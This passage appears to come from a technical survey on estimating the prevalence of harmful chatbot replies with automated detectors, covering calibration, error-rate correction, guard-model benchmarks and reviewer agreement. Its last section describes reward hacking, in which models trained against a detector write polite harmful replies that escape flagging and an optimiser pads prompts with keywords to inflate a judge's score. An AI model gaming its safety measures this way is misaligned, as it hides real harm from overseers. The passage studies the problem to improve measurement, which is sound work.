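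If a detector has the same error rates on two models, comparing their flag rates ranks the models correctly but gives a misleading picture of how much they differ. The flag rates differ by $(s - f)$ times the difference in true prevalence. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, models with true rates of 0.2% and 0.1% have flag rates of 1.158% and 1.079%, so halving the true rate lowers the flag rate by only about 7%.

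The error rates may also differ between models, since models write differently. One might quote the offensive text it has been asked about, or give long medical answers full of drug names, and so set off more false alarms. In this invented example, the detector is twice as likely to flag harmless replies from Model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
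| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Flag rate | 0.66% | 1.08% |
| Prevalence corrected with A's error rates | 0.20% | 0.73% |

Model A does twice as much harm as Model B, but Model B has the higher flag rate. In the last row, the developer measures the detector's errors on Model A and uses them to correct the estimates for both models. The correction is right for A but makes B look even worse, raising B's apparent harm from 1.6 times A's to 3.6 times.

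*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. Two larger models judged whether two small ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had correctly answered exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind under one judge and 11.5 under the other. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma, with a $J$ of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

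The test measured correct answers rather than harm, but the same algebra applies. Checking that the error rates look similar is not enough. In mathematics, the two models were nearly equal and Fiedler found no clear difference in $J$ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind.

### Averaging scores instead of counting flags

With a calibrated detector, the mean score gives the prevalence without a threshold or a correction. To see why, let $S$ be a conversation's score, and let $H$ be 1 if careful reviewers would call it harmful and 0 if not. Calibration means that $\mathbb{E}[H \mid S = t] = t$ for every score $t$. Then

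$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_t t \, P(S = t) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[H \mid S = t] \, P(S = t) = \mathbb{E}[H]$$

If a detector is calibrated, its mean score equals the prevalence of harmful conversations. Among conversations with the same score, the harmful share equals that score, so averaging the scores over all conversations gives the overall harmful share. Prevalence is also expected harm when harm is either 0 or 1. When harm is graded, the same proof requires the average harm at each score to equal that score (0.3 for conversations scored 0.3, for example), which calibration to yes-or-no labels doesn't ensure.

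A detector can be calibrated even if it can't tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, point out that scoring every text with the overall proportion of positive labels is perfectly calibrated on the labelled sample. The mean score on that sample would be exactly right, but the scores would be useless for deciding which conversations to block.

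Counting the outputs that score above a threshold can give the wrong rate of harmful outputs, even when the detector is calibrated. Suppose a calibrated detector scores 1,000 outputs at 0.05 each. About 50 of them are harmful, which matches the mean score of 0.05, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none. If the detector scored all 1,000 at 0.6, the same threshold would flag every one, although only about 600 would be harmful.

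The proof applies only to traffic on which the detector is calibrated, and a detector can be calibrated on a whole population but not on every part of it. *SignalCount* (2026) is a system for estimating how many records in a database meet a criterion. Over 1.66 million pairs of scores and verdicts, its scores added up to 1.01 times the number of positive verdicts. But the ratio was 1.42 for criteria that the system estimated to hold for 1–5% of records, and 0.93 for those it estimated to hold for more than 20%. A harm detector could similarly be accurate on average and still overstate the frequency of rare categories of harm by 40%, and those may be the categories a developer most wants to track.

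### A limit on the error

Without calibration, the difference between the mean score and expected harm still has a limit:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[S] - \mathbb{E}[H]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|S - H|$$

The right-hand side is the average absolute gap between the detector's value and the true value. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the mean, so the error in estimated expected harm can't be larger than this average. $H$ can also be a graded severity, and $S$ can be a flag of 0 or 1.

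For flags, the average gap is the share of conversations the detector gets wrong. In the million conversations above, it makes 9,990 false alarms and misses 200 harmful cases, so the limit is 1.019 percentage points. The actual error is 0.979 points, close to the limit because nearly all the mistakes are false alarms, and the few misses barely offset them. A detector that agrees with reviewers on 99% of conversations can therefore be wrong about expected harm by as much as one percentage point. That is ten times the true rate of 0.1%, so 99% agreement guarantees very little about the accuracy of the estimate.

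For calibrated scores, the limit is much too pessimistic. In the example of 1,000 outputs scored at 0.05, the 50 harmful ones each have a gap of 0.95 and the other 950 a gap of 0.05. The average gap is 0.095, almost twice the expected harm, yet the mean score has no error at all. A tighter limit compares each score with the harmful share of all conversations that received it:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[S] - \mathbb{E}[H]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,S - \mathbb{E}[H \mid S]\,\bigr|$$

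The right-hand side is the detector's average calibration error, which is 0 in this example. To estimate this error, reviewers have to label enough conversations at each score level.

Chen and colleagues recommend the kind of measure that averages over only the worst conversations. For the worst 1%, the limit is 100 times the average gap, because all the mistakes could fall within that 1%.

### When the detector misses the severe cases

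So far, every harmful conversation has counted the same. With severity weights, it also matters which ones the detector misses.

Suppose that of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the million, 950 are mild, with a weight of 0.01, and 50 are severe, with a weight of 1. The total harm is 9.5 + 50 = 59.5. The detector catches 790 of the mild cases but only 10 of the severe ones, perhaps because the severe ones are polite, detailed instructions and the mild ones are insults. Its sensitivity is still 80%, but the cases it catches have a total weight of 7.9 + 10 = 17.9, or 30% of the harm. Dividing by the sensitivity to correct for the missed cases gives 22.4, about 38% of the true total.

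False alarms can hide the shortfall. If the developer counts each of the 9,990 false alarms as a mild case, they add 99.9 to the total. The reported total is then 117.8, about twice the true figure, even though it leaves out four-fifths of the severe cases. If the number of severe cases doubled, true harm would rise by 84%, but the reported total by only about 8%.

Pinterest has a similar problem with views. A post seen a million times counts for more than one seen ten times, so error rates should be weighted by views. Dobi and colleagues warn that if widely seen posts are also harder to label, a convenient test set will give the wrong weighted rates. They therefore measure error rates on posts drawn in the same way as the main sample. For harm, the corresponding quantity is sensitivity weighted by severity, and a developer can't estimate it without finding enough severe cases to see how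 many the detector misses.

### Reusing error rates on new traffic

Measuring a detector's errors takes human labels, so developers want to do it once and reuse the measurements. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) sets out what has to stay the same for this to work. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base dataset, and the researcher estimates how the detector's scores relate to the true labels. In the extrapolation phase, the detector scores a new, unlabeled dataset. The researcher has to assume that some property of the base dataset also holds in the new one, and there are two main candidates.

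To estimate the share of harmful conversations in new data, a researcher can assume that one of two things is the same as in the old data. The first is the *calibration curve*, which gives the harmful share of conversations at each score. If 30% of conversations scored at 0.4 were harmful in the old data, the researcher assumes 30% are harmful in the new data too, and averages these shares over the new scores. The second is the pair of *class-conditional densities*, which are the distributions of scores among harmful and harmless conversations. With a threshold, these reduce to the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so the Rogan–Gladen correction relies on the second assumption.

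When prevalence changes, the two assumptions generally can't both hold for an imperfect detector. The detector in the earlier example flagged 65 of 1,000 interactions (6.5%), with a sensitivity of 80%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a true prevalence of 2%. Next month, it flags 8%. If the error rates are stable, prevalence has doubled to (8% − 5%) / 75% = 4%. If instead the same shares of flagged and unflagged interactions are harmful as before, about 25% and 0.4%, prevalence has only risen to 2.4%, and the flag rate alone isn't enough to determine which estimate is right.

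The choice depends partly on how the labels arise. Card and Smith call a label *intrinsic* if it exists before the text and shapes it, as an author's identity shapes an essay. The class-conditional densities may then be stable, meaning that the text typical of each class stays the same while the sizes of the classes change. They call a label *extrinsic* if people assign it in response to the text, as readers do when they judge a comment toxic. The same words should then get the same label next month, so the calibration curve is more likely to be stable. Card and Smith think most projects that rely on human annotation use extrinsic labels.

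Reviewers' judgements of chatbot replies also look extrinsic. But harmful intent is closer to an intrinsic label, because a user who has decided to run a scam writes prompts that reflect that decision. Harm measured over whole conversations probably involves both kinds of label.

Wu and Resnick show that the calibration curve can shift even for extrinsic labels, because different kinds of text can get the same score. For example, the replies scored at 0.5 might be half violent fiction, of which 10% is harmful, and half polite instructions, of which 90% are harmful, so that 50% are harmful overall. If instructions grow to 80% of that group, the harmful share rises to 74%, even though no reviewer has changed their judgment of any reply.

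Lee and colleagues prefer to assume stable error rates. They argue that the same judge with the same prompt should treat harmful and harmless cases as before, even if their proportions change. But an unchanged judge will miss more harmful cases if those cases have become harder to recognise. Lee and colleagues do discuss relaxing the assumption to allow for other influences on the judge, such as a response's length or style.

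Wu and Resnick ran simulations to measure how much a wrong stability assumption distorts prevalence estimates. In one, a weak detector had a stable calibration curve and the true prevalence in the new data was 33.38%. Assuming a stable curve gave an estimate of 33.32%, while assuming stable densities gave 97.97%. In another, the densities were stable and prevalence had risen from 20% to 60%. Assuming stable densities gave 60.51%, while assuming a stable calibration curve gave 23.91% and missed almost the entire increase. With strong detectors, the wrong assumption produced errors of about 3 to 7 percentage points. A strong detector leaves few conversations in doubt, so the estimate depends less on which assumption is used.

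They then applied both methods to comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Paid annotators labelled about 1,150 comments posted on each platform in August 2021, and Perspective scored the comments for every week of 2022. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under the assumption that the densities were stable, but more toxic under the assumption that the calibration curve was stable. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did, so an ordinary confidence interval would have left out most of the uncertainty.

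### After a model update

In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective had started giving many comments much lower scores. After an update like this, neither the old calibration curve nor the old densities apply, because the same text now gets a different score. They rescored their labelled comments with the new version and fitted a new calibration curve without paying for new labels. Their estimates based on the calibration curve stayed roughly level through the change, while those based on stable densities fell sharply. A sudden and lasting fall in real toxicity that week was unlikely, so they took this as evidence for the calibration-curve assumption in their setting.

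Replacing a language model used as a labeller can have a similar effect. Dobi and colleagues compared several models on posts from one policy area and found that their sensitivities differed by up to 18 percentage points. They use a fixed model version where possible and check each new version against expert labels before using it.

An update to the chatbot is harder to deal with, because the old labels are for replies the new model wouldn't write. Suppose the detector with 65 flags per 1,000 is still running when the developer releases a more polite chatbot. The new model still gives 20 harmful replies per 1,000, but the detector now catches only 8 of them, and it wrongly flags 29 harmless replies instead of 49. The flag rate drops from 6.5% to 3.7%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives a prevalence of −1.7%, and using the old harmful shares among flagged and unflagged replies gives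 1.3%. Both estimates imply a large improvement, although the true rate is still 2%.

Someone has to label replies from the new model to reveal the problem, because the detector would score the old replies exactly as before. Wu and Resnick suggest using such a second labelled sample to find out which properties carried over. They also propose a check that needs no new labels, which is to run two independent detectors and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree. For chatbots, this check is only as reliable as the detectors are independent. If both learned to associate harm with rudeness, a more polite model could skew both estimates in the same way, so that they would agree but be wrong.

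## Controlled comparisons of detectors with human judgments

To correct a flag rate, a developer needs the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Researchers estimate both by running the detector on labeled items and counting the mismatches. The estimates vary widely with the items, the wording of the detector's instructions and the model whose replies it classifies. The labels are also less reliable than their usual name, "ground truth", suggests.

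### False positives and misses on the same items

A single accuracy figure hides which mistakes a detector makes. Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), counted the two kinds separately. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. The items include prompts, chatbot exchanges, statements about social groups, and everyday actions that people had judged moral or immoral. Six general-purpose models and four guard models decided whether to flag each one, and Hu ran a few other models for reference. These are some of the results:

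| Detector | Type | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 84.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | general | 18.6% | 91.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | general | 9.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | general (reference) | 5.7% | 75.1% |
| Aegis 7B | guard | 18.7% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | guard | 13.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard | 4.8% | 65.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | guard | 3.8% | 49.8% |

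(The guard models' figures leave out the moral judgments, which guard models aren't built to make. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage, because their training data overlapped with one benchmark each.)

Llama 3.1 flagged nearly everything, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items, including a statement, with no slurs or swear words, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4.1 mini had similar accuracy (86.4% and 84.7%), but Qwen flagged about three times as many harmless items. When harm is rare, almost all flags are false positives, so if these error rates held in live traffic, a developer using Qwen would report about three times as much harm as one using GPT-4.1 mini from the same conversations.

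These rates probably wouldn't hold in ordinary traffic. XSTest, one of the benchmarks, consists partly of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, which are rare in ordinary use. Some of the misses also reflect different definitions of harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it can apply that policy correctly and still be counted as missing most of the harms in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories.

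How a developer phrases the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Hu asked the general-purpose models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it, then swapped the letters. On the moral judgments, the swap raised OLMo's false-positive rate from 3% to 73% and its sensitivity from 20% to 98%. Llama 3.1's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Hu tested only four small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, an error rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the same grader's error rate with another.

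Choosing the detector with the fewest total errors doesn't solve the problem either. Hu calculated that if no more than 5% of items are harmful, and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo is the best of the six general-purpose models. It ranks first because it raises few false alarms, and its misses hardly affect the total when harmful items are rare. A developer who cares about missed cases has to give them more weight than false alarms.

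Hu converted the benchmarks' existing labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, checked the conversion on 150 items and mostly agreed with it, but no person did the same check.

### Confident mistakes

Averaging raw scores avoids the threshold but requires calibration. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), tested nine guard models on 12 labelled datasets. They computed each verdict's probability from the guard model's logits and treated the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence. They then sorted the verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence and calculated the *expected calibration error*:

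$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of the group's verdicts that were right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. If a detector is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and gets 80 right, the group's gap is 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues regard an error above 10% as poor, and every guard model averaged more than that. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4% on prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% on replies. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on replies. In the cases Liu and colleagues plotted, the guard models made most predictions with 90–100% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified. Error also depended heavily on the dataset. The HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2 had an error of 15.1%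 on HarmBench's replies and 52.5% on replies from WildGuard's test set.

An ECE of zero does not guarantee a correct estimate of expected harm, because ECE groups confident "safe" verdicts with confident "unsafe" ones. Suppose a detector scores 500 replies at 0.9 and another 500 at 0.1, so it is always 90% confident in its verdict. If 81% of the first group and 1% of the second are harmful, the detector is right 405 + 495 = 900 times out of 1,000. This matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. But the mean score is 0.5, while only 41% of the replies are harmful.

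The standard correction for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by a constant $T$ before turning them into a probability. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 and 0.6, setting $T = 2$ lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.80 to 0.67. The scores move towards 0.5 but never cross it, so no verdict changes.

Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. The calibration error fell to between about a sixth and a third of its original value. Liu and colleagues fitted their temperatures on XSTest and applied them to the other datasets, which is closer to what a developer with old labels and new traffic would do. Llama Guard 3's average error on replies fell only from 24.0% to 22.0%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another, although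 the two studies scaled different detectors, so their results are not directly comparable.

Half of Hu's items are harmful, a much larger share than in live traffic. Suppose that in such a mixture, 90% of the items scored at 0.9 are harmful, or nine for every harmless one. If the harmful share drops to one in 1,000 and the detector scores harmful and harmless items as before, the odds become 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of the items scored at 0.9 would be harmful.

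A detector may also work better on one chatbot's replies than on another's. Liu and colleagues split replies to adversarial prompts by which of ten models had written them, and reported nine guard models' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity. Llama Guard 3 scored 91.2% on replies from Starling and 60.0% on those from Llama 2. Eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on Llama 2. Part of this may be an artefact, because F1 falls as harmful replies get rarer even if the detector's error rates stay the same, and Llama 2 may have complied less often. Still, these results give little reason to assume that a detector's error rates are the same for two chatbots.

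### Harmful requests and harmful replies

Many datasets label the prompt, but expected harm depends on the model's reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how different the two are. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and obtained 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and reply. Each prompt already had a label from its source dataset, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded whether each reply complied with a malicious intent.

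The source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious, but the grader found only 3.7% of the replies harmful. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, which sounds like half right and is in fact close to worthless. To see why, compare it with the agreement one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with each other. They would both be "harmful" in 53% × 3.7% ≈ 2% of pairs and both "harmless" in 47% × 96.3% ≈ 45%, for a total of about 47%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the labels cover:

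$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0.06 here, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful replies followed prompts labeled malicious, but only about 7% of the replies to such prompts were harmful. The prompt label therefore has high sensitivity but very low precision as a detector of harmful replies. This is partly due to how "malicious" is defined, since many of the prompts with that label are prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and not requests for anything dangerous.

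The harmful share also varied by model, from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven, so a label attached to the prompt alone could not predict which models would reply harmfully.

Llama Guard 3 shows what access to the reply is worth. The last column follows from the other two and the true harmful share of the 6,998 test pairs, 3.6%:

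| Llama Guard 3 | Sensitivity | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, prompt only | 73.1% | 5.2% | 50% |
| Original, prompt and reply | 44.6% | 17.4% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned, prompt only | 85.1% | 7.1% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned, prompt and reply | 87.6% | 74.9% | 4% |

The original detector would put the harm rate at 50% if it read only the prompts, about 14 times too high. When it also reads the replies, its estimate is still two and a half times too high. The fine-tuned version's estimate is close, but Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues trained and tested it on labels from the same grader, so it has learned to predict that grader's labels. It might match a person's labels less well.

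Given only the first 30% of a reply, the fine-tuned detectors reached roughly 85–95% of their performance on the whole reply, on a measure that summarises precision and sensitivity over all thresholds. A service could therefore start generating an answer and stop if it turned harmful, instead of refusing every suspicious prompt.

A detector asked to judge a reply may still be influenced by the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a single space, which is harmless. When they asked Llama Guard 3 to assess the reply, it gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after the safe prompts and 16% after the unsafe ones. A chatbot with many ill-intentioned users could therefore get a high harm score partly because of what those users typed. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found that scores for a prompt's harmfulness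 can even be lower on prompts that yield harmful replies than on those that don't. However, their outcome labels were automatic, and their three judges agreed poorly, with a kappa of about 0.3.

### Languages other than English

A detector that is less accurate in Bengali than in English will make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous in Bengali than it is. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots, but their results depend on a detector working in ten languages. They ran 61 configurations (each a model with particular sampling settings) on 3,150 harmful prompts and collected 1.9 million replies. The detector, GPT-5.2, graded each reply on a scale from unsafe to safe.

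Some model families gave more unsafe replies in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, as earlier studies had led people to expect. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. For the Grok models, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The same gap would appear if Grok behaved identically in both languages but GPT-5.2 recognised only 56% as large a share of harmful replies in Bengali as in English. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They looked at 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the other language. They also checked whether Grok's "safe" replies were failures to understand the question. Correcting for such failures changed the unsafe share by less than one percentage point.

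Two of the authors labelled another 300 replies to test the grader directly. Kappa between the grader and each author was 0.80 to 0.83. A separate comparison for English gave an average of 0.96, so agreement is presumably lower in other languages. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the annotators relied on Google Translate for the rest, so some of the disagreement may come from translation.

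The 300 replies come to 30 per language. Even if the grader had matched the annotators on all 30 Swahili replies, its true error rate in Swahili could still be as high as 10%. The sample supports the claim that GPT-5.2 is a decent grader across the ten languages combined, but it is much too small to show that the grader is equally good in each, which a comparison between languages requires.

### How closely two reviewers agree

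Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues had two people label 1,050 of their pairs, 150 from each model. The reviewers agreed on 92.57%. From that figure and the number of pairs each of them marked harmful, one can reconstruct the full table:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 10 | 879 | 889 |
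| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Most of the agreement is about replies that neither person thought harmful. At least one reviewer marked 171 replies harmful, and they agreed on only 93 of those, or 54%. Chance alone would produce 78% agreement overall, since both reviewers label most replies harmless, and kappa is 0.66. The first reviewer would report a harm rate of 15.3% for this sample and the second 9.8%. (Both are far above the 3.7% in the full collection, so the sample must have been rich in harmful replies.)

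The grader agreed with the first reviewer on 95.43% of the pairs, more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But it marked 163 replies harmful, nearly the same number as the first reviewer, so it may simply share that reviewer's low threshold for harm. If the second reviewer's standard is right, the grader's harm rate is 58% too high. Even so, researchers often treat agreement like this as enough reason to let the grader label everything else, as Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues did.

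Some statisticians object that kappa is unfairly low when one label is rare. An alternative, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 50%, whatever the mix of labels, and gives the two reviewers 0.85 instead of 0.66. Kappa is more informative for measuring rare harm. If two reviewers read 100,000 conversations and each mark 100 as harmful, with only 50 in common, they agree on 99.9% of the conversations and PABAK is 0.998. Kappa is 0.5, which better reflects that each reviewer marked only half of the conversations the other did.

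### Noise, or a real difference about harm

One can treat reviewers' disagreements as noise. On this view, each reply has a true severity, and reviewers misjudge it because they are tired, read too fast or click the wrong button. Adding reviewers therefore brings the estimate closer to the true severity. If three people each wrongly flag 1% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags only 0.03%. This view suits written policies best. Under a rule against giving out home addresses, nearly every reply has a correct label, and if reviewers keep disagreeing, the developer can rewrite the rule.

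Others hold that people disagree about what harm is, and that averaging hides the disagreement. Suppose a fifth of readers find a joke degrading because it is about people like them, and the rest see nothing wrong. With enough raters, the mean approaches 0.2 and the majority verdict is "harmless". Adding raters makes both results more precise, but the developer still can't tell from them that the joke hurts only one group. The mean also changes if the developer recruits raters from somewhere else.

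The disagreements in the table of two reviewers don't look like pure noise. If both reviewers had made mistakes equally often, their 78 disagreements should have split about evenly, but they split 68 to 10. Either one reviewer was much more careless, or the two had different ideas of what counts as complying with a malicious request. Showing them the same replies a few weeks later would be a simple way to tell. If they disagreed on mostly the same replies again, the cause would more likely be a difference in judgment than carelessness.

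*Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied such differences with a deliberately diverse set of raters. They judged pairs of a prompt and a generated image, so the results may not carry over to text. Lay raters from groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender used their own judgment to score each pair from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five expert raters per pair followed detailed guidelines and answered only "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers then examined whether pairs that a given lay group scored higher also received a larger share of "unsafe" verdicts from the experts.

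The link was weakest for the Latinx and East Asian groups. These raters separated clearly different levels of severity about as well as everyone else. But when the East Asian group's score rose from 1 to 3, the experts' verdicts did not consistently become more severe. A 3 from one group therefore doesn't mean the same as a 3 from another, so adding them up is questionable. Lay raters overall also tracked the experts less closely on biased images than on sexual or violent ones.

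This result is consistent with both positions. The groups might perceive the same harm but use the scale differently, which is noise that a researcher could correct. Or they might disagree about what is harmful, and the experts' guidelines might reflect only some of their views. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate these explanations, because it assumes a single true severity and uses the experts as a proxy for it.

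The experts were not unanimous either. On average, 4.09 of the five gave the same answer, but 3.44 would have agreed on average if each had tossed a coin. Trained professionals in other fields also disagree with each other, including the clinicians who reviewed mental-health conversations for OpenAI.

Lay and expert reviewers are useful for different harms. Ordinary readers can judge whether an insult is hurtful, and there is no obvious reason to prefer a specialist's answer. Judging whether a recipe for a toxic gas would work takes a chemist, and adding more lay readers would not help. If the harm function is a written policy, it makes sense to treat disagreement as error and reduce it. But a developer would do better to publish the estimate under each group's or reviewer's standard, such as 9.8% and 15.3%, than the midpoint when the function is supposed to represent harm to people.

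### What 71 correct out of 72 shows

Even if reviewers agreed perfectly, they would have to read many replies to validate a detector of rare harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured whether fine-tuning makes models behave worse. A classifier based on Llama 3.3 70B labeled each reply to a harmful request as refusing or complying. Reviewers checked 72 of these labels and agreed with 71.

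The observed error rate is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.04% to 7.5%. The upper end comes from asking how high the error rate $e$ could be before a result this good becomes implausible:

$$(1-e)^{72} + 72\,e\,(1-e)^{71} = 0.025$$

The left-hand side is the chance of at most one error in 72 verdicts, and the solution is $e \approx 0.075$. The lower end comes from the same calculation, using the chance of at least one error.

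Now suppose someone used this classifier to measure a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies. Among 100,000 replies, 100 would be harmful. If the error rate above also applied to harmless replies, the number of false positives would be somewhere in this range:

| Error rate on harmless replies | False positives | Truly harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (lower end) | about 35 | 100 |
| 1.4% (observed) | about 1,390 | 100 |
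| 7.5% (upper end) | about 7,500 | 100 |

The check is therefore consistent with flags that are mostly right and with flags that are wrong at least 98% of the time. This doesn't undermine Kaplan's use of it. His models complied with 13% to 38% of harmful requests, and an error of a percent or two hardly affects a difference that large. He also compared models before and after fine-tuning, so errors that stay the same largely cancel out.

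Good agreement on one task doesn't carry over to another, either. Kaplan used the same classifier to label medical advice, and tested it on answers to 200 questions from a dataset that pairs correct advice with subtly harmful advice. It labelled all the correct answers safe but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones. Even with no false positives in 200 correct answers, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is 15 times the prevalence in the example. In a companion check of 60 replies from other parts of the study, an AI assistant read all 60 and Kaplan read only 20, so much of the reference was not human judgment.

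If a detector flags none of $n$ harmless replies, a researcher can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless replies with no false flags. But at a rate of exactly 0.1%, half the flags in the example above would still be false, even with perfect sensitivity. Showing that the rate is below a tenth of the prevalence would take about 30,000 harmless replies. Hu's benchmark, which is large for this literature, has about 700 harmless items.

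Random sampling is even less helpful for measuring sensitivity. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 72 replies has about a 93% chance of containing none, in which case a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers on all 72. Researchers therefore collect harmful replies by other means, such as adversarial prompts or published benchmarks, and the sensitivity they measure applies to the harmful replies they knew how to find.

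## Experiments in which the detector is also the training target or the filter

A detector's sensitivity is an average over the harmful replies in its test set. If a developer trains a model to get low scores from that detector, the model stops writing the harmful replies the detector is good at catching. The old sensitivity can then be badly wrong, even though the detector hasn't changed.

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies to every 1,000 risky prompts. Of these, 90 are blunt and score 0.95, and 10 are polite and score 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector's sensitivity is 90%. The developer then trains the model to lower its scores, and the blunt replies disappear. (The numbers are invented.)

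| What replaces the 90 blunt replies | Flagged | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 90 refusals | 0 | 10 |
| 60 refusals and 30 polite harmful replies | 0 | 40 |
| 90 polite harmful replies | 0 | 100 |

The flag rate is zero in every row, but harm has fallen by 90% in the first row and not at all in the last. The last row is an example of *reward hacking*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines this as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome.

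Training reinforces whatever scores well, so reward hacking doesn't require intent to deceive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the score from a language-model judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The scores rose, but the boilerplate added nothing of substance. Tuning a judge can go wrong in the same way. This judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers had used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

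### Toxicity scores after detoxification

An early test with human raters found that optimising a toxicity score did reduce toxicity, but made high scores much less informative. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) took a model that continued web text and tried removing toxic pages from its training data, filtering its outputs, and steering its internal states away from toxicity as it wrote. With the strongest combinations of these methods, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 44% to 1%.

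At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version of the model. Their toxicity ratings also fell, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings. But after strong detoxification, toxic text was so rare that most of the continuations Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false positives. Among those scoring above 0.75, the average human rating fell to nearly zero while the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85, according to the researchers' employer, DeepMind (2021). In the version with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues thought it unclear whether lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers.

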